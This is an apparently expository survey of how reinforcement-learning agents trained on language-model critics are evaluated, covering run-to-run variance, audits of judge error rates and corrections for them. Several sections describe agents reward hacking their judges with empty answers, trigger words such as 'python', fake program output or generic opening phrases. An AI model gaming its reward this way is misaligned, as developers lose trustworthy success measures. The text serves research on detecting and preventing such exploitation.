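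With standard deviations this large, three runs per reward could easily miss a real effect, so their result doesn't show that the bonus is useless. But a single run per reward could have led them to a confident claim in either direction, and each extra run took only two to three hours.

### Why a spread from one recipe doesn't transfer to another

The measurements above suggest that putting one published standard deviation into the power formula can't replace pilot runs, because the spread changed with the size of the model and with the measure, even within one project.

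The variation between runs also depends on the algorithm. On a simulated hopping robot, Henderson and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 2,854 to 3,076 for the average score of TRPO. For DDPG, another standard algorithm, the interval was 607 to 2,370, about eight times as wide. Using the spread measured on TRPO to judge a comparison involving DDPG would have made the comparison look far more precise than it was.

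Changing only the seed doesn't show how much results vary between implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO on the cheetah task, with the same network size and five runs each. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. Someone who reads about TRPO and downloads a different implementation from the one tested will face this variation.

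Occasional failures also make the spread hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on whether the sample contains one. If the Greek project had used only its first and third seeds, which scored 76.2 and 76.4, the estimated standard deviation would have been 0.14 points instead of 4.4. The researchers warn that they measured their figure on one configuration and that it is only an assumption for others. Published spreads are better used as a warning of how much runs can vary. A researcher still needs repeated runs of the actual recipe, preferably before comparing variants of it.

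### Ten agents and one exploitable judge

The clearest case of repeated training for agents that learn from language-model feedback is in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025). The researchers used GRPO to train a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The critic, a 30-billion-parameter model, received the problem, the agent's response and the reference answer, and its yes-or-no output served as the reward. The researchers repeated the run with ten seeds, and each run lasted 500 steps and produced 8,000 responses.

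A false positive here is a response that the judge accepted but a separate check found wrong. That check was approximate because it only looked for the reference answer in the text or for a matching number. Li and colleagues count a run as collapsed if it produced at least 200 false positives, and five of the ten runs did. The agents had learned to earn the reward with empty responses, which made up 88% of the false positives across these runs and ten similar ones on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

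Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to reject responses it had wrongly approved, and trained ten new agents with it on each set of problems.

| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean false positives per run, MATH | 655 | 42 |
| Standard deviation, MATH | 1,286 | 21 |
| Median false positives per run, GSM8K | 86 | 17 |
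| Average true accuracy, MATH | 15.4% | 19.0% |

The accuracy row shows how easily an average success rate could hide all this. Half the agents trained with the original judge had collapsed, yet the gap of 3.6 points looks like only a modest improvement in the judge.

### Why the mean and standard deviation mislead

Reporting false positives per run as "655 ± 1,286" can mislead readers into thinking that a typical run has about 655, with some variation on either side. One standard deviation below the mean is −631, and a count can't be negative. The usual 95% interval for the mean, about −265 to 1,575, also includes negative values.

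The runs fell into two groups. Five had fewer than 200 false positives each. Since the ten runs total about 6,550, the other five must have averaged more than 1,100. The collapsed runs also differed greatly from one another. The mean and standard deviation imply that the squared counts sum to about 19.2 million, and the largest count must be at least that sum divided by the total, or about 2,900. One run therefore produced at least 44% of all the false positives. The GSM8K results are similarly skewed. With the original judge, the published totals imply a mean of about 660 per run, while the median was 86.

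The collapses also affect significance tests, because they inflate the standard deviation along with the mean. A Welch's t-test on the MATH means gives a p-value of about 0.17, which would normally count as no evidence that hardening helped. Li and colleagues instead used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. The original judge had more false positives in 97 of the 100 possible pairings of a run with the original judge and a run with the hardened one (p = 0.0002).

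Hardening reduced false positives even compared with the runs that did not collapse, which the number of collapses alone cannot show. Of those 97 pairs, 50 involve the five collapsed runs, since no hardened run reached 200. The other 47, out of a possible 50, come from the five runs that did not collapse.

### What to report instead

When outcomes split like this, the most useful number is the share of runs that collapsed, with an exact confidence interval. For five collapses in ten runs, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is 19% to 81%. Ten runs are therefore enough to establish that collapse is not rare with this judge, but too few to estimate its rate precisely.

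By the same interval, zero collapses in ten runs with the hardened judge is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 31%. If the rate were 20%, all ten runs would still avoid collapse about 11% of the time. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives p = 0.03 for collapse in 5 of 10 runs against 0 of 10 on MATH, and p = 0.21 for 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 on GSM8K. Together, the two sets of problems give good evidence that hardening the judge makes collapse rarer, but the experiment can't show that it makes collapse impossible.

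A report should also say how the runs that did not collapse performed, because a low collapse rate is of little use if those agents learn nothing. With only ten runs, the simplest solution is to list all ten results, so that readers can check how much depends on the definition of collapse. When Li and colleagues replaced the agent with a seven-billion-parameter model and kept the original judge, three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives. None counted as a collapse at the threshold of 200, but two would have at a threshold of 150. Researchers should therefore fix the threshold before they see the results.

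The right summary also depends on what a developer can detect. A developer who reads the answers can easily spot blank ones, discard the run and start again. At a collapse rate of 50%, this takes two runs on average for each usable agent. The score of the surviving runs then fairly describes the final product, as long as the compute used by the discarded runs is reported with it. A developer who monitors only the judge's verdicts can't identify the collapsed runs, because blank answers receive favorable verdicts, and therefore needs the results of all the runs, including the collapsed ones.

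Even the collapse rate applies only to a particular combination of agent, judge and settings. In another test, Li and colleagues used a specialized answer-checking model as the judge, and all five runs collapsed because of a different weakness. Their main experiment also used fairly harsh settings, with a tiny agent and only four attempts per problem in each GRPO group. The large code model with the small spreads had 16 attempts per problem, which probably made its updates steadier, though no experiment has tested that factor on its own.

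Researchers are more likely to learn that training can collapse if they repeat the run more times. If each run collapses independently with a fixed probability r, the chance of seeing at least one collapse in n runs is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

| True collapse rate | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

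Three runs would usually be enough to detect a judge that is as exploitable as the one on MATH. But if 10% of runs collapse, a set of three would include no collapse almost three times out of four, and it would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

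## Audits of critics against human labels

Li and colleagues could count their judge's mistakes because every mathematics problem came with a known answer. Many tasks have no answer key, so researchers audit the critic against human labels. They collect a fixed set of attempts, ask people to label each one as a success or a failure, and compare the critic's verdicts with those labels. They can then use the critic's error rates to estimate how far the success rate it computes is from the true one.

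### Counting a critic's mistakes

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, tested a simple critic on 361 attempts at tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a desktop computer. The critic was a vision-language model that, like Sumyk and Kosovan's, received only the instruction and the final screenshot. The reference labels came from OSWorld's own programmed checks instead of people, which turns out to matter. The published rates correspond to these counts:

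| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Failed attempts | 56 | 145 | 201 |

Recall is the share of successes the critic accepts, here 120/160 = 75%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of successes it rejects, 25%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it accepts, 56/201 = 27.9%. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, 120/176 = 68.2%.

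Precision depends on the agent as well as the critic. With the same FPR and recall, precision would be 23% for an agent that succeeds in 10% of its attempts and 91% for one that succeeds in 80%. A precision figure from one agent therefore doesn't apply to a much better or worse one.

### From the true rate to the measured one

Let p be the agent's true success rate. The critic accepts a share 1 − FNR of the successes and a share FPR of the failures, so over many episodes the measured rate q is

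q = (1 − FNR)p + FPR(1 − p) = FPR + Jp, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR

J, or Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to success. For the simple critic on OSWorld, J = 1 − 0.279 − 0.25 = 0.471.

| True success rate | Measured, FPR 27.9% | Measured, FPR 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 40.0% |
| 20% | 37.3% | 47.0% |
| 40% | 46.7% | 54.0% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 57.5% |
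| 80% | 65.6% | 68.0% |
| 100% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The middle column shows that this critic overstates the success rates of agents that succeed less than about 53% of the time and understates those of agents that succeed more often. It also understates improvements. An agent that goes from 40% to 50% appears to gain only 4.7 points, and detecting that smaller gain amid the noise of individual episodes takes about four and a half times as many episodes as detecting the full 10 points would.

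If the error rates stay fixed, a reported gain understates the true gain. But the error rates may change during training. Suppose the agent learns to make its failures look more convincing, so that the FPR rises to 40% while true success stays at 40%. The measured rate climbs from 46.7% to 54.0%, which is more than a real gain of 10 points would have produced.

### Correcting a measured rate

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

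p = (q − FPR) / J

If the critic accepts 46.7% of attempts, the corrected rate is (0.467 − 0.279)/0.471, or 40%. Dividing by J also magnifies every error in the inputs, so the correction is useless when J is close to zero. With 1,000 new attempts, and error rates estimated from the 201 failures and 160 successes in the audit, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If people labeled all 1,000 attempts without mistakes, the standard error would be 1.5 points.

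A change in the error rates does more harm. In the example where the FPR rose to 40%, a researcher who still used the old value would calculate a true rate of (0.540 − 0.279)/0.471 = 55%. The correction would increase the false gain from 7 points to 15. Sometimes the corrected rate is impossible, which at least serves as a warning. For example, a measured rate of 80% from this critic would give a true rate of 111%.

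A critic's error rate can differ between agents even when no agent has been trained against it. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, rescored almost 600 attempts by each of two agents on WebVoyager, a benchmark of website tasks. They compared the benchmark's usual GPT-4o judge with their own much stricter verifier, which they treated as the reference.

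| | Fara-7B (a small agent) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, usual judge | 74.6% | 90.6% |
| Success rate, stricter verifier | 37.9% | 71.0% |
| Usual judge's FPR | 60% | 72% |
| Usual judge's FNR | 1% | 2% |

The usual judge reduced the gap between the agents from 33 points to 16. It was also more lenient towards GPT-5 than towards Fara-7B, perhaps because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes. Correcting GPT-5's score with the error rates measured on Fara-7B would therefore give about 78%, 7 points above the reference.

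### AgentRewardBench and the 70% ceiling

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) audited 12 critics for web agents. Six experts labeled 1,302 attempts by four language-model agents on five sets of web tasks. The most precise of the 12 critics, a version of GPT-4o that received a text description of the final page, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the attempts it accepted were failures. Its precision was 94.6% on basic tasks in office software but 63.0% on longer tasks in the same software.

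Calculating J from precision and recall also requires the share of attempts that succeeded. GPT-4o's figures would imply an FPR of about 18% if a third of the attempts succeeded, and about 36% if half did. The relative error in the judge's total can be calculated without that share, because the ratio of accepted attempts to real successes equals recall divided by precision. GPT-4o accepted about 19% more attempts than the experts did.

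The programmed checks that came with the benchmarks erred in the opposite direction. Their precision was 83.8%, but their recall was only 55.9%, so they counted about two-thirds as many successes as the experts did. A check written for one expected result rejects an agent that finds a different, equally valid one. Papers often treat such checks as ground truth, though by these figures they can badly underestimate an agent's success rate.

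Language models now write many of these checks. *ScaleCUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used machine-written checks as training rewards. In an expert audit of ten attempts per application, the checks agreed with human labels in 82.5% of cases. That figure combines both kinds of error, so it can't be used to calculate J.

### Newer judges, easy cases and hard ones

*OSReward*, from July 2026, is a larger test with newer models. Its 1,019 human-labeled attempts, 440 successes and 579 failures, cover websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows, and the researchers ran 27 judges on all of them. A subset of 284 hard cases consists mostly of attempts on which the human labelers had disagreed. These are the results for five judges, one of which, OS-Shepherd-9B, the researchers trained themselves as a cheap critic:

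| Judge | FPR | FNR | J | A true 40% measures as | J on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 0.80 | 43% | 0.40 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0% | 13.4% | 0.73 | 43% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 0.66 | 57% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 27.0% | 0.65 | 34% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 0.46 | 72% | 0.00 |

The best judge was right on 89.7% of all attempts, a clear improvement on 2025. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 have almost the same J but make opposite mistakes, so their success rates for the same agent would differ by 23 points. Readers therefore can't directly compare success rates from papers that use different critics, even if the critics are equally informative.

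On the hard cases, the verdicts from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are almost uninformative, and Qwen3-VL-30B accepts nearly everything. The researchers chose these attempts for their difficulty, so the figures don't describe a typical evaluation. But many of the failures look like completed tasks, which a lenient critic rewards, so the last column may be the better guide to how critics would judge a trained agent.

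Taking a vote among several judges doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the top three beat the best single judge by about one point.

Price also affects which audit is relevant. *OSReward* estimates that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. A team that trains with the cheaper critic needs an audit of that critic, and can't rely on the error rates of the most accurate model available.

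### Verifiers that look for evidence

Many critics never receive the evidence needed to judge success, such as whether the agent saved a file. The Universal Verifier, a program by Rosset and colleagues, writes a rubric from the task alone. It then searches all the screenshots for those most relevant to each criterion and scores the attempt on that evidence. Rosset and colleagues compared it with two earlier judges on two sets of human-labeled attempts.

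| Judge and underlying model | FPR / FNR, 140 attempts | J | FPR / FNR, 106 attempts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% / 24% | 0.31 | 60% / 12% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% / 44% | 0.46 | 28% / 18% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% / 33% | 0.45 | 40% / 12% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% / 57% | 0.36 | 26% / 29% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% / 32% | 0.67 | 8% / 31% | 0.61 |

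Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design, since giving the older judges a stronger model improved them only modestly. This conclusion holds for WebJudge, which rejected so many real successes with the stronger model that its J fell. It is less convincing for WebVoyager, whose J nearly doubled on the second set and came fairly close to the Universal Verifier's.

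The 8% false-positive rate on the second set is a fairer estimate than the 1% on the first, because the researchers had used the first set to develop the verifier over 32 rounds of changes. Both sets are also small. The accuracy figures imply that the first contains about 59 failures, so a single false positive there would be compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. The second contains only about 18 successes, far too few to estimate the false-negative rate precisely.

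VeriCUA, the system that Sun and colleagues built, also inspects the computer after the agent has finished. It can open files, query databases and take new screenshots, and it may abstain if the evidence is insufficient. On the same 361 OSWorld attempts, its FPR was 13.9%, half that of the simple critic, and its recall was 71.3%, which raises J from 0.47 to 0.57. Sun and colleagues counted abstentions, about 22% of cases, as rejections, which probably lowered the recall. A developer training with such a verifier could instead leave those attempts out of the reward.

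### Mistakes in the reference labels

Some of a critic's apparent errors come from wrong labels. VeriCUA had 28 false positives on OSWorld. According to Sun and colleagues, the benchmark's programmed check had wrongly failed the agent in about 18 of them. Relabeling those 18 attempts as successes would lower VeriCUA's false positive rate from 13.9% to about 5%. If the simple critic had accepted the same 18 attempts, its rate would fall from 28% to about 21%.

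Human labels have the same problem to a lesser degree. Lù and colleagues found 89.3% agreement about success on a subset of attempts with two labelers. For OSReward, three people labeled each attempt independently, and all three agreed on 75% of attempts. Two senior reviewers then settled the disputed cases or discarded them. Discarding unclear attempts makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes cases that a critic will face in training.

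People can also disagree about what counts as success even when they agree about what happened. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the AgentRewardBench experts had labeled successful and judged 8 of them to be failures under their own guidelines. They call this a false-positive rate of 27%, but it is one minus precision, because the denominator is the number of attempts labeled successful. With 30 cases, the 95% interval runs from 12% to 46%.

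Human labels can't serve as an independent test of a verifier if the labelers have already seen its verdict. Rosset and colleagues first had people label attempts without seeing the verdict, then showed them the verdict and its reasoning. About 17% of the judgments changed, nearly all from success to failure. The verifier had pointed out real mistakes that people had missed, but people may also defer to a confident explanation.

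### Progress scores for robots

The formula with J applies to accept-or-reject verdicts, but many robot critics give a progress score. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot videos, each with a reference score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and measured how far each model's scores were from the reference on average. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error at 0.665 points, compared with 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialized for robotics.

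The average distance between a critic's scores and human labels doesn't show whether the critic scores too high or too low. A critic that scores every near miss as perfect can have the same average error as one that scores every perfect attempt as a near miss, but only the first rewards failure. For a claim about success rates, an audit should also report how often the critic gives a 5 to attempts that humans scored below 5.

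Some of the failures in this test are artificial. Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing a successful video with a different instruction or by cutting the video short. People then checked the proposed scores, and the researchers discarded examples that didn't pass. A subset of 1,000 videos from the RoboArena project includes natural failures, and errors on that subset were larger, at 0.768 for RoboReward 8B and 1.002 for the Google model.

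The audit predicted which critic would be more useful. In simulation, more accurate critics produced more successful robots (a correlation of 0.83). On a real robot arm, training with RoboReward 8B raised the success rate on a toy-moving task from 5% to 50%, while training with the Google model raised it to 10% and training with human rewards raised it to 75%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, which is enough to distinguish the two critics on this task, but chance could explain the gap between RoboReward 8B and human rewards.

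### Attempts that the audit never saw

All these error rates describe the attempts in the audit. Training changes the attempts, and even a change in length can affect the error rates. When the OSReward researchers ran eight judges on OSWorld, the average false positive rate was 20% for shorter attempts and 37% for attempts longer than 16 steps. If training moved all of an agent's failures from the shorter group to the longer one, while true success stayed at 40% and recall didn't change, the measured success rate would rise by about 10 points.

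The effect of a deliberate search for high rewards is harder to anticipate. Suppose a critic always accepts some trick that appears in one of every 1,000 attempts before training. An audit of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no example of the trick, and a single example would barely change the FPR. If training then spreads the trick to half of all failures, the simple OSWorld critic's FPR rises from 28% to 64%. An agent with a true success rate of 40% would then score 68%, compared with 47% at the original FPR. The blank answers in Li and colleagues' experiment spread in a similar way.

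The only audit that covers such behavior is one of the trained agent's own attempts. Researchers can label samples of the attempts the critic accepted and of those it rejected, then weight the two results:

p = q × (success rate among accepted attempts) + (1 − q) × (success rate among rejected attempts)

This calculation uses no error rates from an earlier audit. On OSWorld, the simple critic accepted 48.8% of attempts. Of the accepted attempts, 68.2% had succeeded, as had 21.6% of the rejected ones, so the estimate is 0.488 × 0.682 + 0.512 × 0.216 = 44.3%, which matches the true success rate. With 100 labels from each group and a large evaluation, the standard error is about 3.1 points. Labeling 200 random attempts and ignoring the critic would give a standard error of 3.5 points, so a critic this inaccurate saves little human work. To measure a gain, researchers also need to label the baseline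 agent's attempts, preferably without telling the labelers which agent made which attempt.

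## Training experiments in which the critic's errors are known

To study how agents learn from a critic that makes errors, some researchers choose a task that a program can check exactly, corrupt the verdicts in a known way, and train agents on the corrupted verdicts. They use the exact check to measure true success throughout training. Most of these experiments use mathematics or programming tasks, and several have no language-model critic, but they show most clearly how a critic's errors affect what an agent learns.

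The outcome of training depends heavily on whether the critic's errors are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or the answer. A checker that accepts one wrong answer in ten by chance makes random errors, and the agent can't make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. A checker that accepts every wrong answer containing a certain word makes systematic errors, and the agent can learn to write that word.

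### Random errors weaken the learning signal

The previous section used Youden's index J to correct measured success rates, but J also describes how much an agent can learn from a critic with random errors. J equals the average reward for a success minus the average reward for a failure, and it was 0.471 for the simple OSWorld critic. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes any reward common to successes and failures and leaves only the difference between them.

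Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the consequences for an idealized version of GRPO. If p is the agent's true success rate on a task, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in the simplest case

dp/dt = η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the success rate rises or falls. When J is positive, success rises towards 100%. When J is zero, the agent drifts without systematic improvement. When J is negative, wrong answers get more reward than correct ones, and success falls towards zero. The formula also implies that an agent can't learn a task it never solves, because at p = 0 there are no successes to reinforce.

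Rad and colleagues tested this by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. Unit tests supplied the verdicts, and the researchers flipped them at random at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The results are averages over five runs per setting:

| FPR | FNR | J | Problems solved after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
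| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | −12.6 |

According to the theory, random errors change only the speed of learning, and every critic with a positive J eventually leads to the same success rate. The experiment can't confirm this, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still well behind. Most published comparisons also stop after a fixed number of steps, so in practice a noisier critic produces a weaker agent. Many researchers penalize the agent for moving too far from the starting model. With this penalty, according to the same theory, success settles at a level that depends on J, and longer training doesn't close the gap.

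In the two settings with J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their long-run convergence rates, but those rates are better for the critic that never rejects a correct answer, which did worse. The division by σ is a more likely explanation. When the agent rarely succeeds and the critic accepts no failures, accepted answers are rare and each one gets a large advantage. For a success rate of 13% and groups of eight, the average advantage of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by about 0.75 if all the critic's errors are false negatives, and by about 0.60 if they are all false positives.

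J doesn't always predict the outcome, even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives J = 0.2. One seven-billion-parameter model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without flips. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were flipped, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, entirely random rewards, for which J is zero, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The training algorithm may amplify useful habits that the model already had, or the model may have memorized parts of the benchmark, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems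 from the first 60% of their text. Either way, a rise in true success doesn't prove that the agent learned anything from the critic. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the rise happens without the critic's judgement.

### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic checker errors on a simple task, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for 500 steps each, then tested them on 500 new problems. Some checkers flipped verdicts at random, and others followed a fixed faulty rule.

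| Checker used in training | Qwen, % correct | OLMo, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

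Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen model's score by about three points, while one exploitable word reduced it nearly to zero. When the researchers repeated the main conditions with three seeds, the exact levels varied, but "python" always led to a collapse and "Certainly" to a plateau. A 32-billion-parameter model behaved the same way.

The two words had different effects because of the behavior that came with them. Agents rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of an otherwise normal solution. They kept some skill at arithmetic, but once nearly every response contained the word and earned the reward, they had nothing more to learn from. Agents rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. An honest attempt by the untrained Qwen model succeeded only about a fifth of the time, while the fake program always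 earned the reward, so honest attempts tended to score below the group average and training made them rarer.

J does not predict the outcome here because it measures the critic's errors at one moment, and the agent changes them as it trains. In another set of runs with OLMo, the trigger was a three-word phrase. One such phrase appeared in 12.8% of the responses before training, so the checker initially accepted at most about 15% of wrong answers and J was at least 0.85. Accuracy still fell to 2%, whereas the same model had reached 87% with random errors and a J of only 0.5.

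A checker with a lower false-positive rate can produce a less accurate agent. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with checkers that accepted them only above it or only below it. The one-sided checkers made fewer errors at the start, but the agents trained with them ended up less accurate, probably because the reward consistently pushed them towards overestimating or underestimating.

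### Why some triggers do little harm

Egashira and colleagues used a quantity called conditional advantage to explain which triggers matter. They took the responses that contained a trigger, calculated each one's advantage using the exact checker, and averaged the results. A positive value means that responses containing the trigger are correct more often than others in their group. They then trained OLMo on 51 different trigger phrases, one run for each. The researchers published details of four:

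| Share of responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A common phrase linked to wrong answers led to collapse. A rarer phrase, linked to wrong answers about as strongly, did almost no harm because the agent learned to answer correctly before it learned to use the phrase. Phrases linked to correct answers spread along with those answers and then stopped further progress. Each phrase was tested in only one run, so no single result is reliable, but the same pattern held across the whole set.

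The trigger also has to be rewarded reliably for training to collapse. When the checker accepted responses containing "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the agents didn't exploit the word and learned almost as well as with the exact checker. An agent that can learn to answer most problems correctly soon gets more reward that way than by including a word that is accepted half the time.

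The same faulty checker can be disastrous for one agent but harmless for another. Egashira and colleagues also trained a model that had already learned to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so it never encountered the error, and its results were similar to those from training with the exact checker.

False negatives are usually less dangerous than false positives, because an agent can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both improved more slowly than with an exact checker, but neither collapsed.

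Occasional use of an exact checker helped but didn't remove the trigger. When it was used on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the agents learned to combine correct reasoning with the trigger, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. Measuring success with the faulty checker would therefore have given good and useless agents the same perfect score.

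Many real errors offer an agent no general trick to learn. In the programming study mentioned earlier, for example, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward. But according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), the share of reward that went to wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training, even when the researchers doubled the length of training. The errors were concentrated on particular tasks, so a program wrongly accepted on one task was probably little help on the next. Wrong answer keys are also tied to particular questions, but they do more harm. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with a model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

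Language-model judges have exploitable errors, even when they are given the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the agent's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The responses were generic opening phrases with no solution, but a 72-billion-parameter judge consistently accepted them. The same judge was 94.3% accurate on a standard answer-checking benchmark.

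### Predicting which flaw an agent will find

If the harm depends on both the critic and the agent, a useful warning has to measure both. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a measure called exposure:

exposure = N × (share of responses in which the starting agent produces a pattern) × (share of those responses that the judge accepts)

A pattern's exposure is the number of times per training step that the starting agent would be expected to earn a reward with it. This is the share of the agent's responses that contain the pattern, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts them and by N, the number of responses per step, which was 256 in these experiments. In one run, the agent produced the first of two patterns in 2.13% of its responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.33. The agent produced the second in 0.59% of its responses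 and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.35. The agent exploited the first pattern, though a researcher looking only at the judge would have expected it to exploit the second.

Lyu and colleagues began the experiment by auditing seven language-model judges. They collected 14 kinds of response that contain no real answer and submitted an example of each to every judge on 471 mathematics problems. This gave a false-positive rate for each judge on each kind of response.

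They then had to make the agent, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produce the patterns often enough to matter. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the amounts rotated across three seeds so that every pattern appeared at every level. To measure how often the patterns occurred, they drew 4,000 responses from each fine-tuned agent on a hard set of problems and 4,000 on an easy set. They calculated and recorded the exposures before training.

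Finally, they trained the agents with GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Every ten steps, they collected 200 responses to evaluation problems and compared the judge's verdicts with a separate programmed check. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of responses that used it, were wrong, and won the judge's approval rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

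The agent exploited the critic's errors in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-positive rate in six of these runs and was the agent's most frequent pattern in two. In five runs, it ranked first on neither factor.

The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three fine-tuned agents. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with six new starting agents, each trained on two patterns. They chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one pattern and one of exposure's two factors, taken alone, predicted the other. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs. It also roughly predicted when exploitation would start, because a pattern with twice the exposure took about half as many steps to be exploited. In the example above, the predicted step was 82, with a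 90% range of 44 to 153, and exploitation began at step 60.

In four other runs, the researchers used a rule to block one pattern, imitating a developer who patches a known flaw. In the two runs where the block removed the pattern the agents had originally favored, they exploited a different one, 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure correctly identified the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs.

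Exposure has a smaller advantage in predicting whether an agent will exploit a pattern at all. Lyu and colleagues randomly paired exploited patterns with unexploited ones and checked how often each score ranked the exploited one higher. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure did so 97% of the time, the false-positive rate 94%, and the judge's overall accuracy only 38%, which is worse than guessing.

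Two of the judges show why accuracy was a poor guide. One, a fine-tuned version of the other, was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%) but much more likely to accept some of the empty patterns. On hard problems, agents exploited the more accurate judge with all three seeds and the other with only one.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues trained some agents on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and others on easy problems, which it solved five to seven times. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problems, exploitation occurred seven times on the hard problems and never on the easy ones.

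The GRPO formula explains much of the difference. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted about a fifth of all responses to hard problems and about two-thirds of responses to easy ones. Because fewer responses in a hard group were accepted, an accepted trick received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have received in an easy group. On easy problems, a trick that works 60% of the time is no better than an ordinary answer, so training does not favor it.

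The two sets also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests that a critic that works well on easy tasks may not be safe on difficult ones, and researchers often use language-model critics for tasks that their agents seldom solve.

### Limits of the seeded experiments

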